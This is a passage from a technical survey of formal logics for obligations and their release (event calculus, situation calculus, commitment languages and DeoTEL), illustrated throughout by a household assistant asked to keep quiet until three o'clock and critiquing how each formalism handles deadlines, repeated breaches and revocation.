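The axioms put every effect one step after its cause. With one-minute steps, Quiet begins at 13:01 and still holds at 15:00, when Dana would expect the assistant to be free to speak. Hashmi, Governatori and Wynn, in *Modeling Obligations with Event-Calculus*, regard this lag as a defect for legal norms. Some norms bind as soon as the triggering event occurs (their example is taking off one's shoes on entering a mosque), and others bind only after a delay.

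They also point out that an event can "initiate" a fluent that is already true, in which case the event has no effect. Suppose Dana says at 14:00, "Actually, make it four." Quiet is already true, so her second request changes nothing, and the clock still ends the duty at 15:00. One remedy is to put the end time into the fluent, so that Quiet(16:00) continues after Quiet(15:00) ends.

Hashmi and colleagues go further and give obligations their own predicates. When an event triggers an obligation at time T, the obligation comes into force at T + N, where N is a delay that can be zero. They use this to encode three main classes of obligation.

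| Class | In force | Breached if | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual | at one moment | the content is false at that moment | acknowledging a telephone complaint immediately |
| Achievement | over an interval | the deadline arrives and the content has never been true | acknowledging an emailed complaint within two working days |
| Maintenance | over an interval | the content is false at any moment in the interval | monitoring a patient's blood pressure during surgery |

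The two rules about complaints come from an Australian telecommunications code. The same event triggers and ends a punctual obligation, so the obligation is in force for a single instant. The trigger for a maintenance obligation sets its start and a "natural deadline", and the obligation holds at every moment between them unless another event ends it sooner. Dana's request fits the maintenance type well. Her request at 13:00 triggers the obligation without delay, the natural deadline is 15:00, and "I'm free" ends it early.

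Achievement obligations are either preemptive or non-preemptive. An action taken before a preemptive obligation begins can fulfill it. If the assistant orders dinner at eleven and Dana asks at noon for dinner to be ordered by six, the earlier order fulfills a preemptive obligation, but under a non-preemptive one the assistant would have to order a second dinner.

In this system, the axioms generate a violation event at each moment when a maintenance obligation is in force and its content is false. This event can trigger other rules. For example, a violation can create an obligation to apologise, and a further axiom records that the apology made amends. Like the timed logic's operator for making amends, this avoids Chisholm's puzzle.

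Hashmi and colleagues say they "blatantly ignore" norms that take effect retroactively. Retroactive endings are also a problem. Suppose the assistant interrupts Dana at 13:20 and she later says, "Forget I asked for quiet." She might mean only that the duty is over, or that the interruption shouldn't count against the assistant. Artikis and Pitt report that Governatori and colleagues call the first operation abrogation, which removes a norm but leaves the effects it has already had, and the second annulment, which removes those effects as well.

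The Terminates predicate produces abrogation because it changes only later moments. Withdrawing consent under European data protection law works in a similar way. To annul Dana's request, the programmer could delete it from the log and recompute everything, but the record that she made it would be lost.

### Whether a second interruption is free

*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) describes a planner that weighs the value of an agent's goals against the penalties for breaking norms. The planner is written in answer set programming, a related rule language, and like the event calculus it represents a norm as a fluent that persists until an event ends it. In the paper's earthquake example, the agent must not build a shelter within three time units of detecting a shock, and the penalty for breaking this norm is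 5 points.

The program ends the prohibition as soon as the agent violates it, so starting a second shelter a moment later is not a violation. The agent is penalized once and can then keep starting shelters until another shock creates a new copy of the prohibition.

This could give an assistant a bad incentive. Suppose a designer scored Dana's assistant in the same way, with a single penalty of 5 for breaking the duty of silence and a gain of 2 for each piece of news it delivers. Delivering one item scores 2 − 5 = −3, so the assistant should keep quiet. But delivering three scores 6 − 5 = 1, so it does better by interrupting her three times than by keeping quiet. If the penalty applied to each interruption, the three would score 6 − 15 = −9.

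Counting only one breach may be good enough for a planner that just has to decide whether to break a norm. It is right for some norms, such as keeping a secret, because a secret told to everybody is no longer secret. But Dana still wants quiet that afternoon after the first interruption.

Hashmi and colleagues leave the choice to the modeller through a switch called ViolationTerminable. If it is on, the first violation ends the maintenance obligation. If it is off, the obligation stays in force, and every later moment of interruption generates another violation. Dana's request needs it off. (DeoTEL, another formalism, keeps a duty alive by repeating it at each step until it is cancelled.)

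### Why the colleague's remark changes nothing

So far the colleague has had no effect only because the rule for ending Quiet names Dana. A household would probably want something more flexible, such as letting her partner call off the quiet as well. The rule can refer to the speaker's power instead, with s for whoever is speaking:

Terminates(SayFree(s), Quiet, t) ← HoldsAt(Power(s, release), t)

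The power to end a duty is a fluent like any other. If Dana has this power and the colleague does not, the colleague's remark at 14:20 does not affect Quiet, and Dana's remark at 14:30 ends it.

Fornara and Colombetti build this idea into OCeAN, their general model of institutions such as auctions and companies. They separate the act of sending a message from the institutional action that the message is meant to perform. If a is such an action, then, slightly simplified:

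Happens(Declare(s, a), t) ∧ HoldsAt(Power(s, a), t) ∧ HoldsAt(Context(a), t) → Happens(a, t)

A declaration counts as the action it declares only if the speaker has the power to perform that action and the circumstances are right. For example, an auction might not be allowed to open before its start time. The log records that the colleague spoke at 14:20, but no release happened. Somebody still has to program the assistant to treat "she's free now" and "I'm free" as attempted releases.

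In OCeAN, a commitment has a debtor, who owes something, and a creditor, who is owed it. Whoever becomes the creditor automatically gets the power to cancel the commitment. This gives the right result for Dana, who can release the assistant because it owes her the silence.

Creating the commitment is harder. A request in OCeAN only invites the hearer to take on a commitment, and the invitation lapses if the hearer doesn't accept in time. That is sensible between equals, but an assistant that heard Dana and failed to reply would have no commitment to her. The axiom for requests also covers only requests to do something, whereas Dana is asking the assistant *not* to do something.

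A designer could instead give Dana the power to impose commitments by declaring them. Fornara and Colombetti give a similar power to Bob, who may be Mark's boss and can commit Mark to making photocopies.

People can also gain and lose powers through the actions Empower and Disempower. These are institutional actions, so a person needs the power to perform them, and the modeller has to stipulate some initial powers to start the chain. Powers can also depend on roles. For example, a boss can create commitments for employees but loses that power on leaving the role. A household could use the same method to let any adult resident release the assistant from a duty.

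Fornara and Colombetti note that they have not yet distinguished a power that someone can use once from a power that lasts. The difference would matter if Dana said, "My colleague can tell you when I'm free today." By inertia, the colleague would still have the power next month to end Dana's quiet period, unless some rule ended that power at midnight.

They ran two examples through an automated reasoner, which printed each fluent as it changed. In one, a seller and a buyer agreed to exchange a CD for one euro. In the other, an auctioneer opened an auction. Both runs gave the intended results, but neither tested a declaration by someone who lacked the power to make it, as the colleague's remark would.

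### Having the power without having permission

The power to end a duty is different from permission to end it. Suppose Dana had promised a co-author that she would work without a break until 15:00. Saying "I'm free" at 14:30 would break that promise, but it would still release the assistant. The colleague is permitted to say "go ahead", since nobody has forbidden it, but saying it doesn't release anyone.

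In Artikis and Pitt's committee, the chair has the power to close a ballot at any time while voting is open, but has permission to do so only after more than ten time units have passed. If the chair closes it early, the closure still takes effect, but the program records a sanction against the chair. The sanction leads to a penalty only if somebody objects.

A program that confused the two ideas would ignore an early closing and let voters keep voting in a ballot the chair had closed. Dana's assistant would make the same mistake if her promise to keep working led it to stay silent after 14:30.

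Artikis and Pitt's second example is a protocol for sharing a resource, written in a different action language called C+. Users ask a chair for access. The chair has the power to grant access to anyone who has asked, as long as nobody else is using the resource, but is permitted to grant it only to the best candidate. In their sample run, the chair picks the wrong user. That user still gets access, but the chair is sanctioned. One possible penalty is temporarily losing the power to grant access.

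The chair can also revoke access, but only when the user's 60 time units are up and the user is no longer the best candidate. If somebody else is the best candidate by then, the chair is obliged to revoke it. Access therefore continues after the time runs out until the user gives it up or the chair revokes it. If Dana's instruction worked like this, three o'clock would only be the earliest time at which someone could end the duty of silence, and the duty would continue until someone did.

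### The life of a commitment

A program that tracks many duties at once must determine what stage each has reached. Chopra and Singh's *Custard* presents a language for doing this from ordinary databases. A programmer describes a norm in a few lines, and a compiler turns the description into database queries that can each be dozens of lines long.

Their main example is an online store for health records. When a patient signs up, the provider commits to authorising any third party that the patient approves, within a day of the approval. The commitment can go through five stages:

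- created, when the patient signs up
- detached, when the patient approves a third party and the provider has to act
- discharged, when the provider authorises that party
- violated, if the day passes without an authorisation
- expired, if the patient can no longer approve anyone

A prohibition has the same five stages, but the forbidden act violates it, and the prohibition is discharged once that act can no longer occur. Dana's request would be discharged at three o'clock if the assistant had kept quiet until then.

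None of the five stages is a release. A programmer has to write the release into the norm as an exception. With times in minutes, Dana's request might be:

- create: Asked
- violate: Interrupted [Asked, Asked + 120] except Released [0, Interrupted]

An interruption violates this norm if it comes within two hours of the request and no release came before it. The table of releases must list only releases made by someone with the power to grant them.

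The interval after "Released" matters, as Chopra and Singh's condition for detaching the provider's commitment shows. They write it as "Allowed except Revoked", without an end time. By their definition, "except Revoked" is settled only when a revocation can no longer happen, and without an end time that is infinitely far off. Their implementation stores infinity as the last second of the year 9999. Taken literally, if a patient approved a third party and never revoked the approval, the commitment would not detach until then, and the provider could not violate it any sooner.

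The strict definition ensures that once a query reports a stage as reached, no later event can change the answer, as Chopra and Singh prove. If the program reported at minute 50 that nobody had revoked something during the first 100 minutes, a revocation at minute 55 would make that report false. Ending the interval at the interruption allows a definite answer about Dana's norm immediately.

Custard also counts repeated breaches. In another example, the provider must declare a third party "out of compliance" if the third party forwards patients' data more than twice in a year, and each forwarding has its own identifier. Custard would record three violations for an assistant that interrupted Dana three times.

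### Release and cancellation

*Formalizing Commitments Using Action Languages* (Son, Pontelli and Sakama, 2010) includes ways to end a commitment early. The creditor can *release* the debtor, or the debtor can *cancel* the commitment, which in the paper's language also replaces it with a new one. Dana's "I'm free" is a release. If the assistant announced at 13:30 that it would now keep quiet only until two, that would be a cancellation.

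The terminology varies, so a programmer moving rules from one system to another could easily confuse the terms. Fornara and Colombetti use "cancel" for something the creditor does, which corresponds to a release in Son and colleagues' language. A designer would presumably not want the assistant to have this power, because a request for quiet is of little use if the assistant can cancel it.

Son and colleagues also let the creditor assign the commitment to a new creditor, and the debtor delegate it to a new debtor. If Dana's phone transferred her calls to a smart speaker at 14:00, the speaker would also need to take over the phone's duty of silence.

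Their language specifies who is supposed to perform each operation but doesn't check who does. Any action or condition, including a remark by the colleague, can trigger a release if the modeller writes a rule for it. The modeller would have to add OCeAN's check on power by hand.

### What the colleague said, and what he believes

The event calculus treats the colleague's remark as an event with no effects. That is correct for the duty, but it loses information, since he may have just seen Dana close her laptop.

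The deontic cognitive event calculus, developed by Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and colleagues, adds operators for obligation and for what agents say, perceive, believe and know. With these, a program can record that the colleague *said* Dana was free without concluding that she is. The calculus inspired *Modeling artificial agents' actions in context* (Vacura, 2020), which explains that this distinction is needed because a message from another agent shows only what that agent believes. The belief may be wrong, or the message may be deliberately misleading. Vacura's example is a driver who signals right and then starts to turn left.

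An assistant with these operators could believe the colleague and still keep quiet, because Dana can be free without having released it. If the colleague had said "Dana told me to tell you she's free", the program could record a statement by Dana inside the colleague's statement. Dana has the power to release the assistant this way, so the assistant would have to decide whether to believe she sent the message.

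## The situation calculus: actions that create and release obligations

The event calculus starts from a log of what happened. The situation calculus, which John McCarthy introduced in 1963, can also describe courses of events that never happen, so an agent can use it to compare things it might do next. A situation is a finite sequence of actions. S₀ is the initial situation, before anything has happened, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. If each action carries its time, the situation at 13:21 on Dana's afternoon is:

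do(parcelArrives(13:20), do(askQuiet(Dana, 13:00), S₀))

Fluents take a situation as their last argument, so Quiet(s) means that Dana's request for quiet is in force in situation s. Two situations are different if different actions led to them, even if the household is in the same state in both.

### One axiom for each fluent

In 1991 Raymond Reiter proposed a solution to the frame problem that needs only one axiom per fluent. This successor state axiom gives the exact conditions under which the fluent is true after an action:

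F(do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

Here γ⁺ stands for all the conditions under which a makes F true, and γ⁻ for all those under which a makes it false. *Integrating State Constraints and Obligations in Situation Calculus* (Demolombe and Pozos Parra, 2009) gives the example of a robot that moves one unit at a time along a rail. The robot is at position x after an action if it advanced from x − 1, reversed from x + 1, or was already at x and didn't move. Because the axiom is an "if and only if", this list is taken to be complete, so no further axiom is needed to state that a parcel's arrival doesn't move the robot. The household with 200 kinds of event and 50 fluents needs 50 such axioms instead of nearly 10,000.

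The axiom for Quiet is:

Quiet(do(a, s)) ≡ ∃t(a = askQuiet(Dana, t)) ∨ (Quiet(s) ∧ ¬∃t(a = sayFree(Dana, t)) ∧ time(a) < 15:00)

Quiet is true after an action if the action is Dana's request, or if Quiet was already true and the action is neither her release nor at or after 15:00. The colleague's remark doesn't count as a release because he isn't Dana. (A test of the speaker's power, as in the event calculus, could replace her name.)

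A program can find out whether Quiet is true at 14:21 by working backwards through the actions, a method called regression. The latest action, the colleague's remark, came before 15:00 and was neither a request nor a release, so it left Quiet unchanged. The same goes for the end of the alarm, the alarm itself, Dana's permission for her daughter's calls and the parcel notice. The program then reaches the request at 13:00, which made Quiet true, so Quiet is still true at 14:21.

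As in the event calculus, the designer has to add a clock action at 15:00. Without one, if Dana never releases the assistant and it mentions the parcel at 15:05, Quiet still holds in the situation where it speaks and becomes false only afterward. Reiter's later "natural actions", which must occur as soon as their conditions are met, would serve this purpose.

Quiet also records only a request, which the formalization must still turn into a duty. The situation calculus gives every action a precondition, but if Quiet being false were a precondition of interrupting, no history could contain a breach. Demolombe and Pozos Parra illustrate the difference between impossible and forbidden actions with a bus driver at an intersection. A traffic jam physically stops the bus, whereas a red light stops it only if the driver respects the convention.

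### Duties as truth in every acceptable situation

Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, add duties by adapting the possible worlds of standard deontic logic. The worlds become situations, and O(s′, s) means that s′ is "deontically accessible" from s, or roughly that s′ is acceptable by the norms in force in s. Something is obligatory if it is true in all of these alternatives:

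Oblg(p, s) = ∀s′(O(s′, s) → p[s′])

Actions can change which situations are acceptable, so O is itself a fluent and needs a successor state axiom. Kalala and colleagues build theirs from three kinds of action:

- An ordinary action leaves duties alone. The new alternatives are the old ones with the same action added to each.
- An obligation-producing action makes a particular fluent obligatory.
- An obligation-releasing action makes an obligatory fluent true, which ends the duty.

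Their running example is an agent that unlocks a door.

| Time | Action | Duty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The agent walks to the door | none |
| 30 | It unlocks the door | get the door locked |
| 40 | It locks the door | notify the manager |
| 50 | It notifies the manager | none |

The paper's Theorem 5.1 describes how duties are supposed to behave. Φ(a, s) stands for the right-hand side of the successor state axiom for the fluent F, so it is true exactly when F will be true after action a is performed in situation s.

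1. Creation: after the obligation-producing action for F, F is obligatory.
2. Stoppage: if F is obligatory in s and Φ(a, s) is true, F is not obligatory after a.
3. Persistence: if F is obligatory in s and Φ(a, s) is false, F is still obligatory after a.

This suits the door. The duty to lock it survives a walk down the corridor and ends when the agent locks it.

### Dana's duty ends the first time the assistant keeps it

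Let Silent(s) mean that the latest action was not an interruption by the assistant, and let Dana's request be the obligation-producing action for Silent. This departs from the theory, in which such actions create obligations for whoever performs them, so Dana's request would oblige Dana to be silent. O does not take an agent as an argument, so suppose that it covers only the assistant's duties.

At 13:00 the creation clause makes Silent obligatory. At 13:20 the parcel notice arrives and the assistant says nothing, so Silent is true and the stoppage clause ends the duty. If the assistant had read out the notice, Silent would have been false and the persistence clause would have kept the duty in force, so the duty lasts only as long as the assistant keeps violating it.

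The theorem treats every duty as an achievement obligation, but Dana's is a maintenance obligation. A designer could try to express it as an achievement obligation by choosing a different fluent, such as "the assistant has stayed silent from the request until three". That fluent is false until 15:00, so the duty would persist until then and end on time. But after a single interruption, the fluent could never become true, so the duty would never end.

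There is also no clause for revocation. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to order dinner and then says "never mind, I'll cook". Only placing the order ends the duty, so it persists until the assistant orders a dinner she no longer wants. Repeating a request can also produce a contradiction. If Dana asks for quiet again at 13:01, before anything else has happened, the creation clause makes silence obligatory and the stoppage clause makes it not obligatory.

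*Specifying an Obligation Taxonomy in the Non-Markovian Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2025) defines maintenance obligations separately, using an earlier version of the same account. It translates the classes of obligation that Hashmi and colleagues encoded in the event calculus. A maintenance obligation p holds from s₁ to s₂ if p is both obligatory and true in every situation from s₁ to s₂. But under the stoppage clause, the obligation ends at the next step at which p is true, so the definition can't be met for more than one situation.

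The definition has a problem even without that clause. If the assistant interrupts Dana at 13:20, then by this definition it never had a maintenance obligation to breach. A separate formula defines violations, but as printed it covers only failures at or before the *start* of the interval, so it would include an interruption at noon but not the one at 13:20.

The same paper has a compensation action, which must happen whenever a violation makes it possible. For simplicity, Kalala and colleagues assume that nobody violates a duty to compensate. If the compensation is an apology, an assistant built this way would always apologise, and the logic does not cover one that fails to.

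### What remains after a release

The axiom for O is meant to guarantee the three clauses, but it handles releases incorrectly. When an action makes an obligatory fluent F true, the axiom adds that action to each old alternative and keeps only the results in which F is false. For F to stop being obligatory, it only needs to be false in one acceptable situation. The axiom requires it to be false in all of them, so by the definition of Oblg, not-F becomes obligatory.

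For example, suppose a parcel notice makes the phone chime unless Dana has muted it, and a chime counts as an interruption. Dana has muted the phone, but in some of the acceptable situations she hasn't. The notice arrives and the phone stays silent, which ends the duty. The axiom then keeps only the alternatives in which the phone chimed, so the assistant now has a duty to make noise.

In simpler cases, no alternatives remain. Notifying the manager makes "the manager has been notified" true in every alternative, so there are none in which it is false. Any statement about every member of an empty set is automatically true, so everything becomes obligatory, including the notification that was supposed to be finished. The same happens to Dana's assistant at 13:20 if notices don't chime, so it has a duty to stay silent and a duty to interrupt her.

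This contradicts another theorem in the paper, under which every situation the agent can reach has at least one acceptable alternative if every initial situation does. The problem does not show up in the proof of the stoppage clause because the proof starts by assuming that an alternative exists.

That proof also assumes that the releasing action doesn't create an obligation, but locking the door creates one. For such an action, the axiom keeps the alternatives in which the new duty is met, regardless of the old one. If the manager hasn't been notified in any alternative beforehand, then in every new alternative the agent notifies the manager with the door still locked. Having the door locked therefore remains obligatory after the agent has locked it.

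The combined axiom also contains a slip. Its part for obligation-producing actions consists of if-then statements, which all other actions satisfy trivially. Read literally, the axiom would let any ordinary action make every possible continuation of the old alternatives acceptable, which would remove most obligations. The proof of stoppage uses the reading that Kalala and colleagues evidently intended, and the problems above arise on that reading.

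### Giving the duty its own axiom

A more modest approach avoids all this. Demolombe and Pozos Parra (2005), in *The Chisholm Paradox and the Situation Calculus*, use "obligation fluents", each with its own successor state axiom. Dana's would be:

MustBeSilent(do(a, s)) ≡ ∃t(a = askQuiet(Dana, t)) ∨ (MustBeSilent(s) ∧ ¬∃t(a = sayFree(Dana, t)) ∧ time(a) < 15:00)

This is the same as the axiom for Quiet, except for the name. It has no term for whether the assistant kept silent, so Dana's release ends the duty, but obeying or disobeying it does not. A breach is an interruption in a situation where MustBeSilent is true. Claßen and Delgrande give a similar example in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, in which a traffic light turning red removes a vehicle's permission to be in an intersection, even if the vehicle does nothing.

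The drawback is that MustBeSilent is only a label. If the designer adds MustWarn for smoke alarms, the conflict between the two duties doesn't show up in the logic. With O and its alternatives, it would at least show up as a lack of acceptable situations.

### Keeping the less acceptable situations

Robert Demolombe and Andreas Herzig had proposed a fluent like O in 2004. According to Kalala and colleagues, Demolombe and Herzig gave each alternative a level of "ideality" and called something obligatory if it was true in all the alternatives at the highest level. Kalala and colleagues dropped the levels to keep the theory simple.

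The levels might have been worth keeping. When Dana asks for quiet, alternatives in which the assistant speaks could move down a level instead of disappearing. Her release could then move them back up, because they would still exist, though the modeller would still have to list her release among the actions that change the levels.

Claßen and Delgrande also use a ranking, but they rank the future situations that an agent could reach, and their norms apply to actions rather than to states of the world. A norm has the form δ ⇒ γ, meaning that if the agent is committed to doing δ, it ought to do γ. They introduce it with an old puzzle about a man who should not commit murder but, if he does, should do it gently. (They suggest a household robot and an antique vase as a less brutal version.) Dana might have two norms of the same shape:

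1. any action ⇒ don't interrupt
2. interrupt ⇒ interrupt with a soft chime

The ranking comes from a repeated test. A norm is exceptional if the agent can't carry out its condition while satisfying every norm in the set. Norm 2 is exceptional here, because an assistant that satisfies norm 1 isn't interrupting anybody. Norm 1 isn't exceptional, so it drops out, leaving a second set that contains only norm 2. Norm 2 is not exceptional in that set, so the third set is empty. An action's rank is the number of the first set that it satisfies, counting from zero:

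| What the assistant does | Rank |
|---|---|
| Anything except interrupt | 0 |
| Interrupts with a soft chime | 1 |
| Interrupts out loud | 2 |

This deals with Chisholm's puzzle without a contradiction, since the second-best action has the second-best rank. Claßen and Delgrande then add up the ranks of everything the agent does, and nothing lowers the total afterward. An assistant that speaks out loud once scores 2, and one that does so three times scores 6, which is worse, so later interruptions still count against it.

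### Letting Dana revoke a ranked norm

The norms above have no end, but a norm's condition can include a test of a fluent. Dana's first norm could begin with "if Quiet is true", and likewise her second:

1. (Quiet?; any action) ⇒ don't interrupt
2. (Quiet?; interrupt) ⇒ interrupt with a soft chime

The successor state axiom for Quiet then specifies how the request, the release and the arrival of three o'clock change Quiet's value. After Dana says "I'm free", every action has rank 0. Earlier interruptions still count in the total, so the release is an abrogation, not an annulment.

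Claßen and Delgrande don't work through a case like this, and the most convenient part of their method doesn't cover it. They show how to turn norms into a numeric fluent that an ordinary planner can minimise, provided that the ranking is the same in every situation, which they guarantee only for norms that don't test any fluents. In this small example, a designer could write the numbers by hand, giving an interruption a penalty of 1 or 2 if Quiet is true and 0 otherwise.

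The smoke alarm is harder. Suppose a third norm requires a warning whenever the alarm is sounding:

3. (Alarm?; any action) ⇒ warn Dana

At 14:05 no action satisfies all three norms, because a warning is an interruption. So all three are exceptional, none ever drops out, and no action gets a rank. A person would see the alarm as a special case, but the ranking doesn't reflect this because the method computes it separately in each situation. At 14:05 Quiet and Alarm are both true, and norm 3 counts as no more specific than norm 1. The designer therefore has to write "Quiet and not Alarm" into the first two norms.

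The method does recognise special cases when they are kinds of action. In Claßen and Delgrande's example, one shouldn't eat with one's hands, except that pizza should be eaten that way. The method correctly ranks eating pizza by hand above eating it with cutlery, but it ranks not eating pizza above both, so the agent ought to avoid pizza. Claßen and Delgrande acknowledge this side effect, which arises because the method was designed for reasoning about what is normal. If Dana had one norm for announcing calls quietly and another for announcing her daughter's out loud, the assistant's best option would be never to announce her daughter's calls.

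### Duties that stretch over several steps

In the first version of the theory, norms that connect two actions require one to come immediately before or after the other. "If you interrupt, apologise" would mean that the next action has to be an apology. Claßen and Delgrande's sequel, *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints*, loosens this by adding ◇ₖ for "at some point within k steps" and □ₖ for "at each of the next k steps". Under the norm interrupt ⇒ ◇₅ apologise, the assistant must apologise by the fifth action, counting the interruption as the first.

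It may seem natural to write Dana's request the same way:

askQuiet ⇒ □₈ don't interrupt

But k counts actions, and nobody knows at 13:00 how many there will be before 15:00. If k is eight, the duty might end at 14:30 on a busy afternoon or last into the next day on a slow one. Dana also can't end it early by saying "I'm free". The norm's condition is met only once, when she asks, so the norm adds the same rank to the total whether the assistant interrupts her once or seven times. The version that tests Quiet at every step has none of these problems.

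Claßen and Delgrande say that counting actions is crude and suggest two improvements for later work. One is to add real time, so that an obligation could require helping a neighbour today. The other is to allow any condition as a deadline, so that an obligation could require the neighbour's roof to be fixed before it starts raining.

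## DeoTEL: repeating a duty at each step until it is cancelled

Claßen and Delgrande left it to later work to let any condition serve as a deadline. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeoTEL, a logic that allows this. DeoTEL copies a duty from each moment to the next until something stops the copying. It extends answer set programming, the rule language in which Shams and colleagues wrote their planner.

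### Two kinds of "not"

An answer set program is a list of rules. A solver searches for answer sets, which are sets of statements that satisfy the rules and contain nothing superfluous. Cabalar and Moar, in *deolingo*, give an example about a lamp, which in simplified form is:

- light ← power ∧ not broken (the light is on if the power is on and nothing shows that the bulb is broken)
- broken ∨ not broken ← hit (a bulb that someone hits may or may not break)
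- power; hit (the power is on, and someone has hit the bulb)

This program has two answer sets, {power, hit, light} and {power, hit, broken}.

The solver tests a candidate by using it to settle every condition that begins with "not", then checking whether anything could be removed from the candidate without breaking a rule. If nobody had hit the bulb, {power, broken} would satisfy the rules, but it would still satisfy them without "broken", so it isn't an answer set. Soldà and colleagues define this test by separating what is true in a candidate from what is certain. They call a candidate that passes an equilibrium model. Everything true in it is certain, and the rules would be broken if the same things were true but fewer of them were certain. In DeoTEL, a candidate is a sequence of sets, one for each moment, or "state".

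The "not" in these rules is default negation, also called negation as failure. DeoTEL also has explicit negation, ∼p, which needs positive support. For example, "not F i" means that nothing shows that interrupting is forbidden, as on a morning when Dana has given the assistant no instructions. ∼F i, abbreviated P i, means that interrupting is explicitly permitted. Dana's sentence about her daughter's calls gives this kind of permission.

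With both negations, inertia takes one short rule for a true fluent p and a matching one for a false fluent. Writing X for "in the next state", the rule for a true fluent is:

□(p ∧ not X∼p → X p)

If p is true now and nothing shows that it will be false in the next state, it stays true.

### Tolerating a clash once somebody has acted

DeoTEL weakens axiom D, ruling out a clash between an obligation and a prohibition only while the program has no information about whether the thing happens:

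□(O p ∧ F p ∧ not p ∧ not ∼p → contradiction)

If p is true, the agent has violated the prohibition, and if ∼p is true, it has violated the obligation. In either case, the conflict between the obligation and the prohibition can remain in the record.

Soldà and colleagues test this on the gentle murderer puzzle, which Claßen and Delgrande also used. Killing (k) is always forbidden (F k), but an obligation to kill gently (O g) implies an obligation to kill (O k). If the killing happens in the second state, the answer set contains F k in every state, and k, O g and O k in the second. Under the ordinary axiom D, there would be no answer set.

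This is more useful for recording what an agent did than for deciding what it should do. Suppose the assistant had unconditional duties both to warn Dana about the smoke and not to warn her. The program would have no answer set until it specified which duty the assistant would break. A programmer could add a choice rule, like the one for the bulb, to get one answer set in which the assistant warns her and another in which it doesn't. But the axiom doesn't rank the two violations, so it gives no reason to prefer the warning.

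### The repeater

DeoTEL carries duties through time with a special statement called a repeater, which can be written Rep(α, S). Here α is the formula to repeat and S is a set of stopping conditions. Two axioms govern it, with "stop" meaning that at least one condition in S is true:

- Derivation: □(Rep(α, S) → α)
- Propagation: □(Rep(α, S) ∧ not X∼Rep(α, S) ∧ not stop → X Rep(α, S))

Derivation makes α hold in every state where the repeater is in force. Propagation carries the repeater into the next state unless a stopping condition is true now or some rule explicitly negates the repeater in the next state. If neither ever happens, the repeater continues forever, much like a duty written with weak until. Propagation is the rule of inertia with a stopping condition added.

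Soldà and colleagues define both main types of duty this way, with δ for the deadline:

- Maintenance: M(p, δ) = Rep(O p, {δ})
- Achievement: A(p, δ) = Rep((δ ∨ p) → O p, {δ, p})

A maintenance obligation produces a new O p in every state, and the agent fulfills or violates each one separately. The repeater doesn't depend on whether p is true, so the duty continues after a violation. Soldà and colleagues contrast this with a 2013 system by Laura Giordano, Alberto Martelli and Daniele Theseider Dupré, in which a maintenance obligation did not continue after its first violation.

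An achievement obligation produces O p only once, when p happens or the deadline arrives, whichever comes first. If Dana wants dinner ordered by six and the assistant orders it at five, O p appears at five, already fulfilled. If the assistant never orders it, O p appears at six, unfulfilled.

However, a violation requires ∼p, not merely the absence of p. If the log doesn't mention dinner, the program counts the obligation as neither fulfilled nor violated. The programmer has to add a rule that treats any order missing from the log as not having happened.

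### Why O does not apply to a whole deadline

An alternative that might seem simpler is to put O in front of a temporal formula, as in "it is obligatory that the assistant is silent until three". *A Temporal, Deontic, Conditional Logic with Typicality* (Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré) still does this. In its example, an invoice normally creates the obligation O(¬d U pay), where d is the deadline for paying.

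Soldà and colleagues object to this design because of a puzzle that Alf Ross published in 1944. If you ought to send a letter, standard deontic logic implies that you ought to send it or burn it, and you could fulfil that second obligation by burning the letter.

Deadlines make the problem worse, because an obligation to pay by January implies obligations to pay by February, by March, and so on. One payment therefore fulfils any number of obligations that nobody stated. Dana's request would likewise imply a duty to be silent until 13:21, another until 13:22, and so on for every minute up to 15:00. A single interruption at 13:20 would breach 100 duties, only one of which Dana imposed. A designer could not use that number to count breaches or to attach a penalty to each.

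In DeoTEL, O(send ∨ burn) is equivalent to O send ∨ O burn. It follows from O send, but this is harmless because it means only that at least one of the two acts is obligatory. Repeaters with different deadlines are separate statements, and neither implies the other. The drawback, which Soldà and colleagues acknowledge, is that fewer temporal obligations can be derived. For example, a duty to pay by January does not imply a duty to have paid by February.

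The repeater also makes cancellation possible. In DeoTEL, O X p is equivalent to X O p, so an obligation about the next state is always an obligation *in* the next state. If the assistant's duty at 14:29 had the form O X∼i, then O ∼i would hold at 14:30 whatever Dana said then. Giordano, Martelli and Theseider Dupré dropped one direction of this equivalence in another 2013 logic so they could cancel duties. Soldà and colleagues keep the equivalence and cancel the repeater instead.

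### Quarantine, with a cancellation and an emergency

The main example in the paper is a set of pandemic rules. Each formula in the table has a □ in front of it.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| If you test positive, stay in quarantine until you test negative | positive → M(quarantine, negative) |
| If you test positive while in quarantine, report your quarantine before you test negative | positive ∧ quarantine → A(report, negative) |
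| While you are breaking quarantine, don't report that you are in it | O quarantine ∧ ∼quarantine → F report |
| If you break quarantine, pay a fine by the end of the month | O quarantine ∧ ∼quarantine → A(fine, month-end) |
| The end of the lockdown cancels the duties to quarantine and to report | lockdown-ends → ∼M(quarantine, negative) ∧ ∼A(report, negative) |

Suppose a man tests positive on Monday while in quarantine, goes out on Wednesday, stays out, and tests negative on Friday. He breaks his quarantine duty on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. If he hasn't reported by Friday, reporting is obligatory because of the deadline and forbidden because he is out. The weakened axiom D allows this conflict as long as the program establishes whether he reported. He could have avoided the dilemma by reporting on Monday or Tuesday.

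Separate breaches do not always lead to separate fines. All three breaches produce the same statement, A(fine, month-end), so paying one fine at the end of the month covers all three. If he pays on Wednesday and is still out on Thursday, he owes another fine. To charge him for each day, the rule would have to give each day's fine its own name.

If the lockdown ends on Thursday instead, the cancelling rule makes ∼M(quarantine, negative) true that day. This stops the duty from propagating from Wednesday, so being out on Thursday breaks no rule. Wednesday's breach stays on the record and the fine for it is still due, because nothing cancels that repeater. In event calculus terms, the duty is abrogated rather than annulled.

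For emergencies, Soldà and colleagues make the quarantine duty defeasible. They replace O p with Oᵈ p, which stands for "not P∼p → O p", so p is obligatory unless there is explicit permission for the opposite. Mᵈ is the maintenance obligation built on this. They also define a permission that lasts until a deadline, and use it in a further rule:

- Pᵐ(p, δ) = Rep(P p, {δ})
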